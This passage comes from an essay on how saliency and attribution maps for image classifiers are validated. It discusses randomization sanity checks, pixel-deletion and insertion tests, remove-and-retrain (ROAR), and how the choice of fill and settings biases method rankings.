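Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps by changing the network instead of the photograph. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps did, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same pictures when every weight was random. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel found the same problem with the deconvnet, which reproduced fine details of a cat photograph in a VGG-16 with random weights. Max pooling was largely responsible, since a small random network gave only noise until they added a pooling layer with its switches. In the trained VGG-16, deconvnet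 pictures for different classes were nearly identical. They also hardly changed when a tiny alteration to a panda photograph made the network classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat.

So in the 2013 validation, a recognizable projection is weak evidence of what a unit has learned, even if it appears in the right place. Repeating the patch test on a network with random weights would have shown how much of the match came from training. But the later results don't prove the 2013 pictures wrong, because Nie and colleagues projected class scores, not single feature maps, and found that training does affect which parts of the photograph survive in the picture.

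These methods had done well in the removal tests. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with occlusion, and the deconvnet came second in the AOPC comparison. But a map can score well on a removal test by copying the prominent shapes in a photograph, because those shapes often belong to the labelled object. Adebayo and colleagues show that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images similar to some saliency maps. An edge detector would therefore be a more demanding baseline for a removal test than a random order.

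*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the randomization test's results depend on the images used. The paper used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation marked the relevant object for a trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random model. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed, so a method that fails the original test may still be useful for some tasks.

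### What the test shares with the maps it judges

Removing pixels is partly independent of gradient methods because it needs only the network's outputs, so an error in the backward pass cannot affect it. It can also produce evidence against those methods, as it did on SUN397, where ranking pixels by gradient saliency did worse than ordering them at random.

A deletion test is much less independent as a check on occlusion maps. If it follows the order of an occlusion map and uses the same patches and fill, the first patch it removes is by definition the one that lowers the output most, so no other map can do better at that step. This is true even if the output fell because of the edges of a grey square on a white wall and not because of anything the square hid. In that case, the map and the test agree because they share the same error.

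After the first step, an occlusion map has no such guarantee, because it measures each patch alone while the test removes them together. Take the earlier photograph with two dogs, either of which is enough for a probability of 0.9, and add a patch of grass that lowers the probability slightly more than one dog does:

| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
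| Grass, dog, dog | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Dog, dog, grass | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

The occlusion map ranks the grass first because covering it lowers the probability by 0.10, compared with 0.09 for either dog. This ranking gives the largest drop at the first step but a worse result on the test as a whole. RISE hides many cells at once, so it is more likely to reveal that the dogs can replace each other. This may partly explain why it did better than the sliding patch.

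Using occlusion therefore doesn't fully explain RISE's success, but it does give RISE an advantage over Grad-CAM. RISE makes its maps from photographs with regions set to zero, and the deletion test also sets regions to zero. Fong and Vedaldi's masks match the test more directly, because the program that makes them searches for a small deletion that lowers the class score. A good deletion score for such a mask mainly shows that the search succeeded. Checking whether the mask also marks the evidence for the label would require a test with a fill that the search had not used.

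### How the settings affect the score

The size of the removed pieces matters because small, scattered holes create more edges. A hundred isolated pixels have 400 sides bordering the rest of the photograph, while a block of 10 by 10 pixels has 40. The highest values in a noisy gradient map tend to be scattered, so removing single pixels in that order may disturb the network even if the pixels carried little information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested six methods on VGG-16, using zeros or random noise as the fill. It attributes the drops in output to both lost information and the unfamiliar look of isolated pixels.

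A better fill reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple inpainting program to replace the removed pixels. With integrated gradients, the network's output fell fastest at first but then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a network, and notes that occlusion and relevance propagation avoided adversarial examples. Integrated gradients may therefore have ranked pixels that easily fool the network above pixels that are evidence for the label. A single score such as the area under the curve can hide this, because curves with different shapes can have the same area.

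Deletion and insertion also favor maps of different shapes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested one occlusion-based method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that sharper maps got better deletion scores, while more spread-out maps got better insertion scores. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does so well on insertion and the paper's own method does so well on deletion. It argues for deletion because the first steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas its insertion test starts from a black image. This argument holds for the early part of a deletion curve, but not for the part where most of the photograph is already black.

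### Removing pixels and training again

Training a new network on the altered photographs should make the fill less unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for remove and retrain. The experimenter ranks the pixels in every photograph by importance, removes a fixed share of them, starting with the highest-ranked, then trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels.

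On artificial data in which most inputs were useless, accuracy after retraining did not fall until removal reached the informative ones, at 75%. The test should behave this way, because after retraining, the fill that replaces removed inputs no longer lowers accuracy by itself.

Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method and level of removal, so comparing three methods at five levels would take 75 training runs. Zeiler and Fergus needed 12 days to train one network on their graphics processor, so 75 runs would have taken them almost two and a half years.

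A more basic difficulty is that the new network is not the one that produced the maps. Suppose the original network recognizes boats by their hulls, and a correct map marks the hulls. With the hulls removed, a new network can learn to recognize boats by their sails instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are removed. ROAR therefore measures how much irreplaceable information the marked pixels contain, rather than how much the original network relied on them.

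The new network can also learn to recognize objects by the outlines of the holes. A map that marks the object precisely may then score worse than one that marks a shapeless area around it.

The results do seem to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. Removing the pixels ranked highest by guided backpropagation or integrated gradients did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, and slightly better than the paper's own method, but its lead over that method largely disappeared when the method's maps were smoothed. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so a score that improves with it partly measures smoothness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of the same kind in ROAR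 and in a related test, ROAD.

Researchers have nevertheless continued to use ROAR. A later version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* lists eleven studies from 2019 to 2025 that used it to compare attribution methods.

### Forty ways to hide a pixel

The test has many settings, and the ranking of methods can depend on which ones are chosen. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes pixel perturbation as the most popular way to evaluate attribution maps of images, and notes that different versions of it produce conflicting rankings. Even without intending to mislead anyone, a researcher with a new method could try several fills and region sizes and report only the combination in which that method ranks highest.

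Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to resolve these conflicts. They first scored the reliability of each way of hiding pixels, based on how far the altered images fall outside the range the model can handle. Methods of hiding pixels with similar scores tend to produce similar rankings of attribution methods, so differences in reliability explain part of the disagreement.

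Blücher and colleagues then remove pixels in two orders. Removing the most influential pixels first should make the output fall quickly, and removing the least influential first should keep it high for as long as possible. Which order is more informative about a map depends on how reliable the fill is, so they combine the two results into one measure, the symmetric relevance gain. Combining them helps because a fill that lowers the output by 0.1 wherever it is used lowers both curves by 0.1 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the fill does more damage in some parts of a photograph than in others, part of the disturbance remains.

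With the combined measure, the rankings were consistent across 40 ways of hiding pixels, so a researcher can no longer change the winner so easily by changing the fill. But consistent rankings can still be wrong, because all 40 tests remove pixels and record the output, and so can share an error. For example, a map that copies the prominent shapes in a photograph might do well on all of them for the same reason the deconvnet did well in 2015.

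### Training the network to expect holes

Another way to make removal fairer is to hide random parts of the photographs while training the network that the maps are supposed to explain. The training images then already include hidden patches, so the network doesn't need to be retrained for every map. Because the patches are placed at random, their shapes reveal nothing about the label. Sridhar and colleagues' 2026 correction applies a similar idea to an already trained model.

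Hiding parts of images during training changes what a network learns, so it can't show whether a map was right about a network trained only on complete photographs, like the one Zeiler and Fergus describe. Singh and colleagues used this effect to make networks respond to more of an object. Hiding parts during training is still suitable for comparing attribution methods, or for a network that someone is about to build.

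The network that Simonyan and colleagues used for the first ImageNet saliency maps would have been a better subject for the patch test, but their paper reports no occlusion maps. They had set random parts of their training photographs to zero to make the images more varied, so the network had already been trained on something like a grey patch.
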